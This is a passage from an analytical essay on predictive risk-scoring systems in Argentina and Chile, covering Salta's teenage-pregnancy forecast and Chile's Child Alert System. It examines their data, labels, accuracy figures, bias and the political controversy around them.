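Without a stated action, nobody could judge whether a forecast was worth making. In the earlier hypothetical, the model flags 221 of 1,000 girls, including 86 of the 100 who will become pregnant. Suppose the ministry offers counselling and contraceptives at a cost of $10 per girl, and that this prevents a third of the pregnancies in any group. Offering them to the flagged girls costs $2,210 and prevents about 29 pregnancies, or about $77 each. Extending the offer to the other 779 girls costs $7,790 and prevents about five more, at roughly $1,670 each. A government that values preventing a teenage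 pregnancy at more than $1,670 should make the offer to every girl, and so does not need the model.

Now suppose the action is a year of home visits, which has the same effect but costs $500 a girl. The cost of preventing one pregnancy rises to about $3,900 among the flagged girls and $83,500 among the others, so ranking the girls could save a lot of money. The forecast is most valuable for expensive and intrusive actions, where a false alarm would also do the most harm to a girl and her family.

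### Who could see the data

In a report for the World Wide Web Foundation, Juan Ortiz Freuler and Carlos Iglesias described an app that several charities used to collect information in a standard format. Each charity could see only the data it had gathered, but the government could see everything. Hagerty and colleagues, summarizing that report, name the most notable participants as CONIN, a foundation that works on child malnutrition, and TECHO, a housing charity that began in Chile. Microsoft supplied the basic technology. The data was on a server outside Argentina, and the ministry maintained that this complied with the relevant laws. Eticas Foundation adds that Salta gave Microsoft full access to the database, and says it is unclear how the company stored and processed the data.

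Microsoft described the information as voluntarily provided. Ana Pérez Declercq, director of the Observatory of Violence Against Women, said in WIRED that it would be difficult for families to refuse, since they depended on the ministry for vaccinations and free milk. A signed consent form would not show whether a head of household had signed willingly or for fear of losing the milk.

Microsoft built an earlier system with CONIN that is easy to confuse with the pregnancy model. El Cronista's *Desnutrición* describes a live map of people in vulnerable situations, which took three years to build and cost Microsoft $75,000. Survey staff entered answers to 120 questions about subjects such as education, family and health, and Salta's government was already using it. A video that the ministry posted in 2016 promotes what appears to be the same system. The narrator says that Marta, whose son has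 Down's syndrome and kidney disease, had never asked CONIN for help, but the software analysed her son's data and "produced an alert". Abeleira also says in the video that instant data sharing lets the ministry work with "priests, police, teachers and tribal leaders" in certain places.

This remark would be alarming if it described who might learn that a 12-year-old was likely to become pregnant, but Hagerty and colleagues point out that nobody in the video mentions pregnancy, although one frame shows an icon of a pregnant woman. They also leave open whether CONIN's staff carried out the survey behind the pregnancy model. A technical connection between the two projects is plausible because the same ministry, company and charity took part in both, but Hagerty and colleagues found no proof of one.

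### How the project became a national dispute

Urtubey and Microsoft presented the project at a company event in Buenos Aires on 20 March 2018, but it attracted little public attention. That changed on 11 April, when the governor appeared on the television programme El diario de Mariana. Congress had begun hearings on legalizing abortion that week, and the broadcasters showed him on a split screen beside live footage of a demonstration for abortion rights. He publicly opposed legalization, so the press immediately connected his enthusiasm for the model with the debate.

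Two days later, the news site El Destape ran a headline about a deal between Urtubey and Microsoft "to spy on" the people of Salta. In the same article, Urtubey replied that the idea would have been science fiction twenty years earlier and that using the available tools was now just good sense. Zuazo (2018), in *Algoritmos y desigualdades*, credits Argentine journalists with circulating the Microsoft code and finding that a foundation with strong ties to the Catholic Church was behind the model. But Microsoft had already named the foundation, CONIN, in its own announcement, as Pedace and colleagues note. The government never made public the terms on which it chose CONIN.

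On 16 April, nine writers published an open letter in the Salta newspaper Cuarto Poder titled "¿Inteligencia artificial o artificios patriarcales?" (*artificios* can mean devices or tricks). The writers considered the system dangerously inadequate for a problem with such complex social and economic causes. In May, national anger over the case of the ten-year-old rape victim forced Urtubey to repeal the 2012 provincial abortion law.

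The ministry answered LIAA's technical criticisms at the request of Ortiz Freuler and Iglesias, and Pedace and colleagues summarize its reply. Officials accepted that the model in the GitHub post had been tested on reused training data, but stated that the "current" model used independent databases. That may be true, and it would fix the error, but they offered no published test to support it. They also called the data appropriate because they regularly updated and retrained the model. Retraining could help only if fieldworkers returned to the same girls years later, and Pedace and colleagues mention no such visits in their summary.

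Finally, officials denied that the data were biased, arguing that the ministry worked only with vulnerable people and wanted predictions only about them. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the survey left out rich families, but it doesn't address LIAA's concern about hidden pregnancies. The GitHub post later disappeared, and Pedace and colleagues do not claim to know why. An archived copy from 12 April 2018 survives.

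In their September 2018 report, Ortiz Freuler and Iglesias objected that the government had not involved the people affected. They also asked the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's impact and explain its theoretical framework, meaning how the model was supposed to relate to the problem of adolescent pregnancy. To explain the framework, officials would have had to write down the missing part of the specification. According to Hagerty and colleagues, the ministry acted on none of the three requests.

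Microsoft had promoted the project at its launch as innovative and unique in the country. That winter, a regional internet governance meeting in Buenos Aires held a session on algorithms and inequality. Zuazo, who spoke there, reports that the organizers had invited private sector representatives but that none attended.

Public claims about the system seem to have stopped after a new provincial government took office in 2019. When WIRED returned to the case in 2022, the province had released no official data on accuracy or outcomes, and it was unclear whether officials had ever suspended the programme. WIRED credited feminist activists and journalists with a "grassroots audit". Argentina had no national AI rules that would have required a formal one. Their work forced the discussion, but they could audit only what Microsoft's developer and the ministry had made public. No record shows whether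 officials contacted any girls, or how many.

### Competing explanations

The critics largely agree that the system was bad but explain its faults differently. LIAA blamed poor method and unsuitable data. This explanation has the best documentary support because anyone can check it against the archived GitHub post. It accounts for the inflated accuracy and the gap between the label and the governor's claim, but it does not explain why a survey used to predict pregnancy contained nothing on contraception. LIAA left the political setting aside, deliberately or not, though its researchers warned that the errors could lead officials to take the wrong measures.

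Pedace and colleagues argue that the fault began earlier, with values. In their view, no AI system can be neutral, because people define the problem, choose the data and the algorithm, and decide how much error to tolerate. That argument applies equally to a well-made model of diabetes, so it cannot show what was wrong with this one. Their stronger, more specific charge is that whoever defined the problem treated teenage pregnancy as a natural fact about girls and ignored the responsibility of the men and boys involved. The list of variables supports this charge. They also observe that prevention, the official aim, is absent from the process.

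Paz Peña and Joana Varon see a political purpose in the Salta system. In GISWatch's *Decolonising AI*, they place Salta among the many governments that use automated tools to distribute public services. They call the idea of predicting teenage pregnancy "the perfect excuse" for opponents of reproductive rights to declare abortion laws unnecessary. Hagerty and colleagues interpret Peña and Varon (2019) as saying that the system's makers designed it to counter the legalization of abortion.

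Besides the governor, Carlos Abeleira opposed legalizing abortion and told a newspaper in 2019 that his ministry "defends children from their conception". CONIN's founder, the paediatrician Abel Albino, testified against the bill in July 2018 and has long opposed contraception and sex education. The dates are weaker evidence that the tool was built for the abortion debate. Fieldworkers gathered most of the data in 2016 and 2017, and Eticas Foundation dates the partnership with Microsoft to June 2017, ten months before the hearings. Opponents of legalization promoted the tool during the debate, but no document shows that they commissioned it for that purpose.

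The missing questions on contraception fit the political explanation, but the ministry may also have reused a general household questionnaire, such as the one for the malnutrition map, that wasn't designed to study the causes of pregnancy. Both explanations could be true, given Albino's opinions and his foundation's part in that map.

Hagerty and colleagues argue that the Salta platform continues an older Argentine tradition of watching poor women in the name of social improvement. In the early twentieth century, Argentine doctors promoted *puericultura*, a eugenic theory of child-rearing that held mothers responsible for the physical and moral quality of the population. The state sent social workers to inspect crowded tenements, and in 1934 reformers proposed "eugenic fertility records" that would list a woman's race, colour and religion. The Argentine Eugenics Society held its last conference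 in 1970. The clearest link between this tradition and the platform is Albino, who titled a book *To Govern Is to Populate*, after a nineteenth-century slogan for European immigration, and told the Senate that Argentina was "dangerously empty".

Officials again visited poor homes and kept files on mothers while asking little about fathers. This resemblance doesn't establish what the model's makers intended, and Hagerty and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of Albino's personal involvement is unknown. Albino also thought the country needed more people, which makes him a somewhat unlikely partner for a programme to prevent births, though he specified that it needed "people of quality".

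Knowing what happened to girls after they were flagged would help to choose between these explanations. An appointment for contraception would weaken the political explanation considerably, while a visit from a priest would support it somewhat. Pedace and colleagues mention a ministry video, with the governor and Albino, that describes the role of "the churches" as fundamental. This points towards church involvement of the second kind, but the video is publicity and doesn't set out a procedure for flagged girls.

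### Copies in other places

Other governments were interested in the system even though Salta had published no evidence that it worked. Eticas Foundation lists the Argentine provinces of Tierra del Fuego, La Rioja, Chaco and Tucumán, as well as La Guajira in Colombia, as negotiating to adopt it. Hagerty and colleagues cite press reports that Salta had already shared it with other provinces and with Colombia, where the plan was to use it in the "most vulnerable areas". Neither source reports that officials in any of these places used it to score any girls, and the outcome of the talks is unclear.

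Campina Grande, a city in north-east Brazil, was also due to use the tool. Coding Rights (2021) describes it as a Microsoft Azure system for predicting school dropout and teenage pregnancy, developed in partnership with governments in Argentina and Brazil. It is unclear whether officials in Campina Grande ever acted on its predictions.

A model trained on neighbourhoods in the city of Salta would have worked poorly elsewhere. Another government could have trained its own version on a local survey, but using the same label would have reproduced the main fault.

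### A prevention plan without individual scores

While Salta was developing its model, Argentina's national government was starting the National Plan for the Prevention of Unintended Pregnancy in Adolescence (Plan ENIA), which did not need predictions about individual girls. The plan aimed to prevent unintended pregnancies, a narrower category than Salta's label, which counted every pregnancy. It also aimed to prevent sexual abuse and violence.

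Plan ENIA's *Implementación y dispositivos del Plan Nacional ENIA* (2018) describes counselling for adolescents in schools, health services and community spaces. The plan's staff also helped schools improve sex education and clinics improve sexual and reproductive health care. Amnistía Internacional's *El embarazo no intencional en la adolescencia* (2024) presents the plan as a policy against inequality, with education as a fundamental tool. A girl could get counselling through her school or clinic, however likely anyone thought she was to become pregnant. If she didn't need it, she lost perhaps an hour, and officials did not record her in a file as a future mother.

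Such a plan can still use data to decide where to work, but simple counts provide much of the information it needs. Of the province's 4,914 adolescent births in 2017, 197 were to girls aged 10 to 14, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Cada día 13 adolescentes salteñas se convierten en madres* (2018). A ministry can break figures like these down by district to see where services are most lacking without identifying anyone.

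It is harder to say how much Plan ENIA achieved. UNFPA Argentina reports that official figures show a decline in births to adolescents, and Amnistía Internacional says the plan had positive results. Two of the plan's former coordinators and the coordinator of its monitoring system helped write UNFPA's summary, *Plan ENIA 2017-2023* (2025), so they know the plan well but have a stake in its reputation.

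Adolescent births in Salta can fall for reasons other than Plan ENIA. They dropped about 13 percent, from 5,565 in 2015 to 4,859 in 2016, before the plan had begun, and then rose slightly in 2017. From January 2021, the new abortion law could also reduce births without reducing pregnancies. Comparing similar districts that joined the plan at different times would give more convincing evidence of its effect, particularly if researchers counted unintended pregnancies as well as births. The plan's design is a stronger reason to prefer it to Salta's model, because the plan offered services directly connected to its aim and did not need a working forecast to do so.

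The national health ministry ran the plan until early 2024 and then left it to the provinces. The plan was still needed. In 2022, 120 adolescents a day had a child in Argentina, three of them under 15, according to UNFPA Argentina. In Salta, the birth rate among girls aged 10 to 14 is twice the national rate.

### Starting from the girls' experience

UNFPA Argentina's January 2026 study of Salta suggests what the ministry might have measured if it had started with prevention. In 2024, Andrea Flores and Gabriela Ferro of the National University of Salta interviewed twelve young mothers who had become pregnant at 15 or younger. UNFPA had expected many of these pregnancies to be connected with sexual abuse. Most of the young women did not report abuse, or did not identify it as such, but two did. All of them described the father as a boyfriend, partner or husband and the sex as consensual.

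Many of the girls had received information about contraception too late. Some had received wrong information or did not know how to use the methods. The ministry's dataset could not have distinguished these girls from those who had learned in time.

A specification that started from the aim would have treated preventing unintended pregnancy and detecting abuse as separate tasks. To prevent unintended pregnancy, the ministry would need to know whether girls get correct information before they start having sex, whether they can get and use contraception, and whether a clinic will see them in private. It could learn much of this from confidential surveys and checks on schools and clinics, then direct money to the places that do badly. The specification would include this action from the start, and the ministry could judge success by whether fewer girls in those places had unintended pregnancies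 than in comparable places that had not yet received help.

Detecting abuse requires different information, including the father's age and how the relationship began, both of which Flores and Ferro covered in their interview guide. It also requires trained staff whom a girl can talk to safely. Her answer may not be enough, because a girl of 14 may sincerely describe a relationship with an adult man as consensual. A model trained on reported abuse would therefore miss many of the most important cases.

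The interviews also complicate the case for Plan ENIA, because information and contraceptives were not always enough. Social norms in Salta present motherhood as a life project in itself, even for very young girls, and in rural and Indigenous communities girls may see it as their destiny. Some asked what other life project there was for them. A clinic cannot provide one, so the specification might also need to cover secondary schooling and paid work. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and since the researchers found participants mainly through schools, they probably heard less from young mothers who had dropped out.

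## Chile: family separation as a stand-in for harm to children

Chile's Child Alert System (Sistema Alerta Niñez) avoided the timing error in Salta's forecast. Its builders had reviewed seven foreign tools, including the Salta model. Using official records, they could describe each child as of June 2016 and then look up what had happened to that child by June 2018. But the records showed only what the state had done about a child, so the builders used a court's decision to separate the child from the family as their main sign of harm.

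*The Child Alert System* (Valderrama 2021), written for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, reconstructs the model mainly from the builders' 2019 final report. That report became available through a transparency request. The ministry has published no comparable account.

### From children at risk to separated children

On 11 March 2018, his first day in office, President Sebastián Piñera promised a system that would find children at risk in time. His examples were children who drop out of school, leave home, take drugs or commit a first crime. Child protection was already an urgent political issue because more than a thousand children had died in care homes between 2005 and 2016, according to *Risk Scoring Children in Chile* (2022), a critique by CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. Later in 2018 the new Undersecretariat for Children drew up a longer list of outcomes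 to prevent, including teenage pregnancy, psychiatric illness, child labour, sexual exploitation, abuse and abandonment.

In September the social development ministry invited bids for a targeting instrument to identify children "at risk of harm". Officials said the system was meant to estimate each child's risk of suffering a violation of rights, a phrase broad enough to cover everything on the list. The only bid, for 159 million pesos (about $231,000), came from Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the project, had earlier designed a child abuse model that New Zealand's government decided not to use and a screening tool for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*, a project page from her research centre, CSDA, describes a three-month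 contract from November 2018, but the work continued until mid-2019.

No Chilean database records violations of rights. The builders first proposed to label children by whether the courts or police had referred them as victims, whether they had received protection services, or whether they had died. They eventually chose contact with SENAME, the National Service for Minors, as the closest thing they could observe to a violation of rights. At the time, SENAME ran both child protection and juvenile justice. Chile closed it permanently in January 2026, as TVR reported.

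They tried five versions of this label, each covering the two years from 1 July 2016:

- entry into any SENAME programme, from parenting support to separation;
- entry into a programme for serious problems, such as therapy after sexual abuse;
- the same, without programmes that the juvenile justice department had started;
- separation, which meant living in a residence or with a foster family by court order, or being in juvenile detention;
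- the same, without detention.

The model that predicted family separation (including detention) performed best, and about equally well at all ages, so the builders focused on it. Valderrama could not find out which target the ministry finally adopted.

Each step made the question easier to answer from official files but took it further from Piñera's promise. Under the separation label, a girl who leaves school and starts taking drugs counts as a negative case unless a court removes her from her family or detains her. A boy whose father beats him also counts as a negative case if nobody reports it, or if SENAME responds with therapy while he stays at home.

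*Evidencia que protege* (Contreras and Orchard, 2026) reports that carers maltreated 39 percent of Chilean children in 2023. The protection service that replaced SENAME saw 226,695 children in the year to March 2024, or about 5 percent of under-18s. In 2024, courts issued 15,688 separation measures, or 351 for every 100,000 children, according to the *Informe Anual 2025* (2026) of the Defensoría de la Niñez, Chile's ombudsman for children. That is fewer than one measure for every hundred children whom carers maltreated in 2023. The numbers should differ, because much of this maltreatment would not justify taking a child from home, but a system that predicts separations covers only a very small part of the problem.

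Family separation also leaves out most of what the protection service does. In June 2023, about a tenth of the children in its programmes were in foster or residential care, according to Servicio de Protección's *Niños, niñas y adolescentes en programas de protección*.

### What a separation order records

Separation has some merits as a label. Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia (2019) describes it as a provisional measure of last resort, so it should mark serious cases. A judge has to order it, so false records are probably rarer than in a file of hotline calls. Its main weakness is that it misses many harmed children.

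The label also reflects a court's decision, and courts differ. Los Ríos, in southern Chile, has 722 separation measures per 100,000 children, about twice the national rate, according to the Defensoría de la Niñez's *Diagnóstico sobre la situación de derechos de la niñez y adolescencia 2026* (2026). In neighbouring La Araucanía, separation makes up 15.8 percent of all protection measures, compared with 9 percent nationally. Families in these two regions may have worse problems, but Atacama, in the north, also has a high separation rate (515 per 100,000) even though its child poverty rate in 2017 was slightly below the national average. A child's chance of receiving the label probably depends partly on local judges and on whether a foster family is available.

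The living arrangements the label covers have also changed. In 2010, 79.7 percent of children in alternative care lived in residences (UNICEF, 2019). By July 2025, two-thirds were with foster families, and about three-quarters of those families were relatives. The same label can therefore describe a baby in an institution and a teenager who has moved in with her grandmother. It also covered a 15-year-old in detention for robbery, whose record shows what he was accused of doing but not necessarily anything an adult did to him.

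Separation may also protect a child rather than harm them, for example when the father is violent. A child is a positive case whether the court was right to remove them or acted too hastily.

Piñera gave the best argument for using separation as the target. In April 2018 he said the new undersecretariat's fundamental task was to keep children out of SENAME homes, because a child's natural place is with the family. If that was the aim, separation was itself the event to prevent, and it didn't have to be justified as a proxy for harm. But the ministry should then have called the score a risk of separation, and its staff would also have had to ask, for each child, whether preventing the separation was a good idea.

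### The data and the predictors

The dataset contained 3,928,865 living children who were under 16 on 30 June 2016, which is close to the total number of children of that age in Chile. It included children from well-off families, although the state usually had less information about them. This conflicts with CHRGJ's objection that the tool covers only families who use public programmes. The builders randomly assigned two-thirds of the children to training and one-third to testing.

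For each child the builders assembled 280 possible predictors:

| Source | Predictors | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| SENAME | 75 | Programmes the child or family had been in |
| Ministry of Education | 57 | Enrolment, school results, parents' education |
| Chile Crece Contigo, the national early childhood programme | 39 | Risks in pregnancy and early childhood |
| Census | 37 | Social vulnerability around the home |
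| Social Registry of Households | 32 | The family's social and economic position |
| Crime statistics | 24 | Offences around the home |
| Civil registry | 16 | Age, sex, family composition and similar facts |

Sixty-one of these predictors describe the child's surroundings, mostly within 300 or 1,000 metres of home. As in Salta, the files held more about mothers than fathers, partly because Chile Crece Contigo collects its information during pregnancy. Valderrama does not blame the system's builders for this gap, but a model built on these files is poorly placed to identify a dangerous father who rarely appears in them.

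The builders coded the predictors as ones and zeros and replaced every missing value with a zero. For a predictor such as "many burglaries near the home", a zero could mean that there were few burglaries nearby or that nobody had matched the child's address to the crime data. To reduce this problem, the builders added columns marking children they could not find in a given source. This lets a model adjust for missing data on average, but it still treats all children missing from a source alike.

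About 80 percent of the children were missing from Chile Crece Contigo's risk files, and about 66 percent had no neighbourhood crime data. The programme began in 2007, so it could not have followed the older children's mothers during pregnancy. It also gets its information from public health centres, so a mother who saw a private doctor might have had every risk on the list and still have a zero recorded for each one.

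### Two problems with time

The builders needed two years of follow-up, but SENAME dealt only with people under 18. A 17-year-old in June 2016 would have left its files before June 2018, so the builders excluded everyone aged 16 and 17. They still recommended using the model for this age group, assuming that its risk factors were similar enough to those of 14- and 15-year-olds.

That assumption is doubtful for a label that includes detention. In 2018, 46 of every 1,000 Chileans aged 16 and 17 entered the juvenile justice system, compared with 21 of every 1,000 aged 14 and 15, according to the Defensoría de la Niñez. The higher rate is a good reason to check whether the risk factors differ, though it does not prove that they do. The builders could have checked this for 16-year-olds by following them for one year instead of two.

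The second problem is that officials update administrative records over time. The builders used data gathered in 2018, so some entries might not have reflected what the state knew in June 2016. Suppose a court sent a girl to live with her aunt in 2017 and somebody then updated her address. The model would use her new neighbourhood to "predict" the separation that caused the move. This problem, called data leakage, also affected Salta's model.

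The builders recognized the risk and wrote that the ministry would have to identify such predictors, which they called "forward-looking variables", once the system ran on live data. Their test could not detect the leak because the test children's files came from the same 2018 extract. The test results are therefore probably somewhat too good, though nobody outside the ministry can tell by how much.

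The random split may also have made the results look slightly better than they were. As far as Valderrama describes it, the split did not keep siblings together, so children who shared a home, a neighbourhood and often a court case could appear in both the training and test data. But the final model was too simple to memorize millions of families, so this probably mattered much less than the near-copies in Salta's test data.

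### Why the builders chose LASSO

The builders compared five methods and chose LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". In its usual form for yes-or-no outcomes, it gives each predictor a weight β, adds up the weights of the predictors that apply to a child, and converts the sum into a probability. An ordinary regression picks the weights that fit the training data best. LASSO picks the weights that make this total as small as possible:

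prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β₂₈₀|)

The second term penalizes nonzero weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a predictor reduces the error by less than its weight adds to the penalty, LASSO sets that weight to zero, which removes the predictor from the model. If two predictors carry nearly the same information, LASSO may keep one and discard the other, so a predictor's absence does not show that it is irrelevant to children's safety.

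LASSO performed at least as well as two more complex models. With all the predictors and all ages together, its AUC on the test children was 0.942. XGBoost, a form of the boosted trees used in Salta, reached 0.940. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 1.000 on the children it was trained on but only 0.913 on the test children, which suggests that it had partly memorized the training data. LASSO also produces a list of weights that an official could read and a family could dispute, though the code is not public.

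### How many separations and deaths the scores found

The LASSO models that predicted separation had AUCs of about 0.88 to 0.95, depending on the age group and the predictors, so they ranked a separated child above a child who was not separated about nine times in ten.

The builders also checked what share of the separated children had scores in the top 5 percent. This is the true positive rate at that threshold. They then did the same for children who had died of any cause within the two years. The model had not been trained to predict deaths, so they served as an outside check. The "single" models in this table are those trained on all ages together:

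| Share with scores in the top 5% | 0–3 | 4–5 | 6–13 | 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated: separate model for each age group | 0.744 | 0.727 | 0.525 | 0.552 |
| Separated: single model | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.743 | 0.775 |
| Separated: single model without SENAME predictors | 0.401 | 0.456 | 0.522 | 0.632 |
| Died: separate model for each age group | 0.170 | 0.086 | 0.154 | 0.221 |
| Died: single model | 0.116 | 0.048 | 0.152 | 0.252 |
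| Died: single model without SENAME predictors | 0.085 | 0.095 | 0.167 | 0.356 |

These are strong results for predicting separation. Picking 5 percent of children at random would find about 5 percent of the separations, while the models found between 40 and 78 percent.

The results for deaths are much weaker. Among children aged 4 and 5 who died, the single model placed 4.8 percent in its top 5 percent. If the builders took the top 5 percent within each age group, that is no better than picking at random. Among those aged 14 and 15, the best version placed 35.6 percent in the top 5 percent, about seven times the random rate.

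The model could still be a good measure of abuse despite these low figures, because many children die of cancer or in road accidents, and such a measure should not find most of them. Deaths are also few, so the percentages can vary a lot by chance. For example, the three figures for ages 4 and 5 are consistent with a total of 105 deaths, of which the three models found 9, 5 and 10, and the difference between 5 and 10 could easily be luck. For the oldest group, the builders also used violent deaths and, for girls, pregnancy as outside checks. Violent deaths are closer to the harm that the ministry wanted to prevent, but they are even rarer.

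### How many flagged children would be real cases

Valderrama points out that the builders' report gives no false positive rate and no table of right and wrong predictions. Without these or the base rate, a reader cannot work out what share of flagged children were later separated.

A hypothetical example gives an idea. Suppose 0.5 percent of children are separated within two years, and 74 percent of those are in the top 5 percent of scores. Among 100,000 children, 500 are separated and the model flags 5,000, including 370 of the 500. The precision is

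(0.74 × 0.005) ÷ 0.05 = 0.074

or about 7 percent. The other 4,630 flagged children stay with their families. A flagged child is almost 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child, and still has a 93 percent chance of not being separated.

Valderrama's account does not give the true base rate for 2016 to 2018, but later court figures suggest that 0.5 percent is realistic. Between 2020 and 2024, the annual number of separation measures per 100,000 children ranged from 265 to 352, according to the Defensoría de la Niñez. Totals for two consecutive years range from 0.54 to 0.68 percent. The share of children newly separated would be a little lower because a child can receive more than one measure, but including teenagers in detention would raise the label's rate. At a base rate of 0.7 percent, the precision in the example would be about 10 percent.

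Most of these false alarms come from the threshold. If a model flags 5 percent of children and only 0.5 percent are separated, at least nine in ten flagged children will be false alarms, even if the model is perfect. A 5 percent threshold makes sense if the flag leads only to an offer that costs little and does no harm, or if many of the other flagged children also need help. Many of them may well need it, because much maltreatment never leads to separation, but the builders' figures do not show this. Valderrama could not find out whether the ministry had set its threshold at 5 percent, 10 percent or something else.

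Another problem is that the test may have included children whom the local offices would have passed over. The offices that received the scores
skipped children who were already in court or in SENAME's network. But the test covered children in general, and Valderrama mentions no step that removed children with an open SENAME case or already living in care from the dataset. These children would be the easiest cases to predict.

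Suppose that 300 of the 500 separated children in the example were already in the network, and that the model flagged 290 of them but only 80 of the other 200. The overall true positive rate is still 74 percent, but it is 40 percent among the children whom the offices could contact. If 2,000 of the 5,000 flagged children were in the network, only 80 of the other 3,000 were separated, a precision of under 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but the ministry could quickly calculate the real ones, which would describe the system's usefulness better than any figure in the table.

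### Choosing the target that the model predicts best

The builders focused on family separation because their models predicted it best. That is a poor reason on its own, because an outcome can be easy to predict without indicating harm. For example, a model with census data could predict almost perfectly which region a child lives in.

A better argument for the choice is that all five labels were meant to reflect the same thing. If each measured harm to children with only random recording errors, the label with the fewest errors would tend to be the easiest to predict, and the builders would have been right to prefer it. Also, a target that no model can predict is useless for ranking children, however well it matches the policy.

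But the errors in these labels are systematic. A separation is often the last stage of a case that SENAME has handled for some time, and 75 of the predictors describe the earlier stages. When the builders removed those predictors, the single model identified 40 percent of the separations among children under 4, down from 69 percent. Some of the model's success therefore came from predicting the end of a case from its earlier stages. This is useful for managing SENAME's caseload but less useful for finding children whom nobody has noticed.

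Removing the SENAME predictors made the single model worse at finding separations in every age group but better at finding deaths in three of the four. The differences are small except at ages 14 and 15, where the share of deaths it found rose from 25 to 36 percent, and chance may explain some of them. Still, this is the pattern that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warn about when the label is a proxy.

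The builders could have chosen a label more soundly by training a model on each of the five and seeing which model's scores best matched evidence from outside SENAME. They had data on deaths and teenage pregnancies to use as that evidence, but Valderrama reports no such comparison between the labels. Hospital records of injuries would have been more informative, since injuries are more common than deaths and more closely related to abuse. The original proposal mentioned medical insurance data, but the final sources do not include them.

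The builders considered training the model to predict deaths related to abuse. They rejected this because such deaths are rare and hard to predict, and because it would be strange to visit a family with a score from a model trained on data about children's deaths. Both objections are reasonable, but the second concerns how to talk to families and does not make separation a better measure of harm.

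Contreras and Orchard propose a narrower question, whether a child already in the protection service will be maltreated again. They want trained staff to answer it with a structured guide, and they oppose relying on an algorithm built on administrative data, partly because it may overestimate the risk for Indigenous and other excluded groups. They are developing the guide with the service, so they have a stake in it. An advantage of their question is that new harm is less likely to go unrecorded among these children, whom the service already knows, than among children in general. But their guide would not find children the service has never met, and finding them was the Child Alert System's original purpose.

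### Poorer families in the files

Poorer families in Chile have more contact with the state because they are more likely to apply for benefits, use public clinics and deal with social workers. This affects both the label and the predictors in the Child Alert System. Officials are more likely to notice harm in a poor home, so the label misses more of the harm in rich ones, much as clinics missed the villagers' diabetes. The predictors also contain less about rich families, so the model has little information for identifying a rich child in danger.

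The builders acknowledged that the model might have "reduced capability" to identify high-risk children from better-off homes and might overestimate the risk for poorer families. They tried to measure this gap using the state's socioeconomic classification of households, but the classification was missing for about half of the children under 4, and apparently for about a fifth of those aged 14 and 15 and 28.5 percent overall. These children are unlikely to be a random sample. Families join the Social Registry of Households to receive benefits, so the classification was often missing for the children who would be most useful for measuring the gap.

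Among children whose class was known, the poorest groups had more separations and more deaths. A family cannot easily hide a child's death from the state, so the deaths suggest that poorer children really do face more danger and that biased records do not explain the whole difference in separations. The model was also more sensitive for poorer children, meaning it found a larger share of their separations.

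These findings don't show whether the score exaggerates the difference between classes. To find out, the builders could have compared poor and rich children with the same score, as Obermeyer and co-workers did with Black and white patients. If the rich children died violently or went to hospital with injuries more often than the poor children, the model would be underestimating the danger to rich children. There may be too few deaths to run this test on deaths alone, which is another reason to want hospital records.

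Critics also object to the neighbourhood predictors, which include burglary, unemployment, drunkenness, drug use and the share of single-parent homes. Valderrama expects them to raise the scores of children in poor areas where these problems occur together. CHRGJ calls them direct measures of poverty, which is too strong for a variable such as burglary, though most of them probably rise with poverty. They may also affect the scores less than it seems, since two-thirds of the children had no neighbourhood crime data. The published material does not include the weights, which would show how much each predictor matters.

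The builders tried to reduce the class gap by removing the SENAME predictors. According to Valderrama, they concluded that this lowered performance at all ages except 14 and 15, though in the table above it also lowered the single model's performance on separations at those ages. They judged performance mainly by how well the model predicted separation, so a change that made the scores fairer but less like the courts' past decisions would have looked like a loss. At a workshop for the ministry, they recommended training frontline staff about the model's lower sensitivity for richer children. Staff can keep this in mind when they see a low score, but the training doesn't help them notice children who never appear on their list.

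The builders did not treat race in the same way. CHRGJ quotes them as writing that in Chile "we frankly don't see similar concerns about race" to those in the United States. Paz Peña, who has also criticized Salta's model, found this hard to understand given the evidence of racism in Chile. Indigenous groups have the country's highest poverty rates, so a model that gives poor families higher risk scores will probably flag Indigenous children more often. The builders' report also doesn't analyze disparities by sex or region, although the differences in separation rates between regions were a good reason to do so.

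Their main reply to the concern about class was that a high score leads to an offer of help that a family can refuse. They contrasted this with tools that predict reoffending, where a mistake can keep someone in prison. This is a fair point about false alarms. If a case manager offers a poor family support it does not need, and the family can say no without consequences, the error does far less harm than a wrongful investigation would. An unexpected visitor who says that a child is at high risk may still frighten or shame the parents.

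The reply works less well for children the model misses. A voluntary service doesn't help an abused child in a wealthy home if the model never lists that child, and the more valuable the help is, the more the child loses by not being offered it.

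## Chile: what local offices did with the score

The score's builders defended it by saying that it led only to an offer of help, which a family could refuse. Whether this was true depended on the staff of the Local Childhood Offices (Oficinas Locales de la Niñez), which the social development ministry began setting up with municipalities in 2019. The first 12 offices were a pilot. Valderrama reconstructs how they worked from the ministry's technical guidelines and its replies to transparency requests.

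### From the ranked list to a family plan

The ministry's software can calculate risk scores for children whose parents have never asked the local office for anything. It also checks whether each child it scores belongs on the office's list. It marks a child "does not apply" if the records show that someone is already violating the child's rights, that the child has a case in court, or that the child is in SENAME's network. It marks the other children "to be assigned" and ranks them by score.

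The office's coordinator receives the list and divides the highest-ranked families among the case managers, who each handle at least 40 cases at a time. A case manager has ten working days to make three attempts to reach the parents. If nobody answers, or the parents decline, the coordinator assigns the next family on the list.

If the parents accept, the case manager visits the home, interviews the family and fills in a structured assessment. This is normally a scale from the University of North Carolina that covers parenting, safety, the home and the child's well-being. The case manager can add problems that the records missed and discard unfounded ones. The family then has to approve a care plan of up to four months that sets out goals and services. Some families also see a family therapist employed by the office. At the end of the plan, the case manager repeats the assessment to see whether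 the risks have fallen, then follows the family for up to six months.

Local offices used the score to decide whom to approach, and a person who had met the family decided what it needed. Salta never specified nearly this much. The ministry could also have used the first home assessment to test the score, because the assessment described how a family was doing rather than whether a court would later remove a child. It could have compared how common serious problems were among families chosen by the model and among families who reached the office in other ways. This test would have been imperfect, because it would have left out families who refused, and case managers might have looked harder for trouble when they knew a child had a high score.

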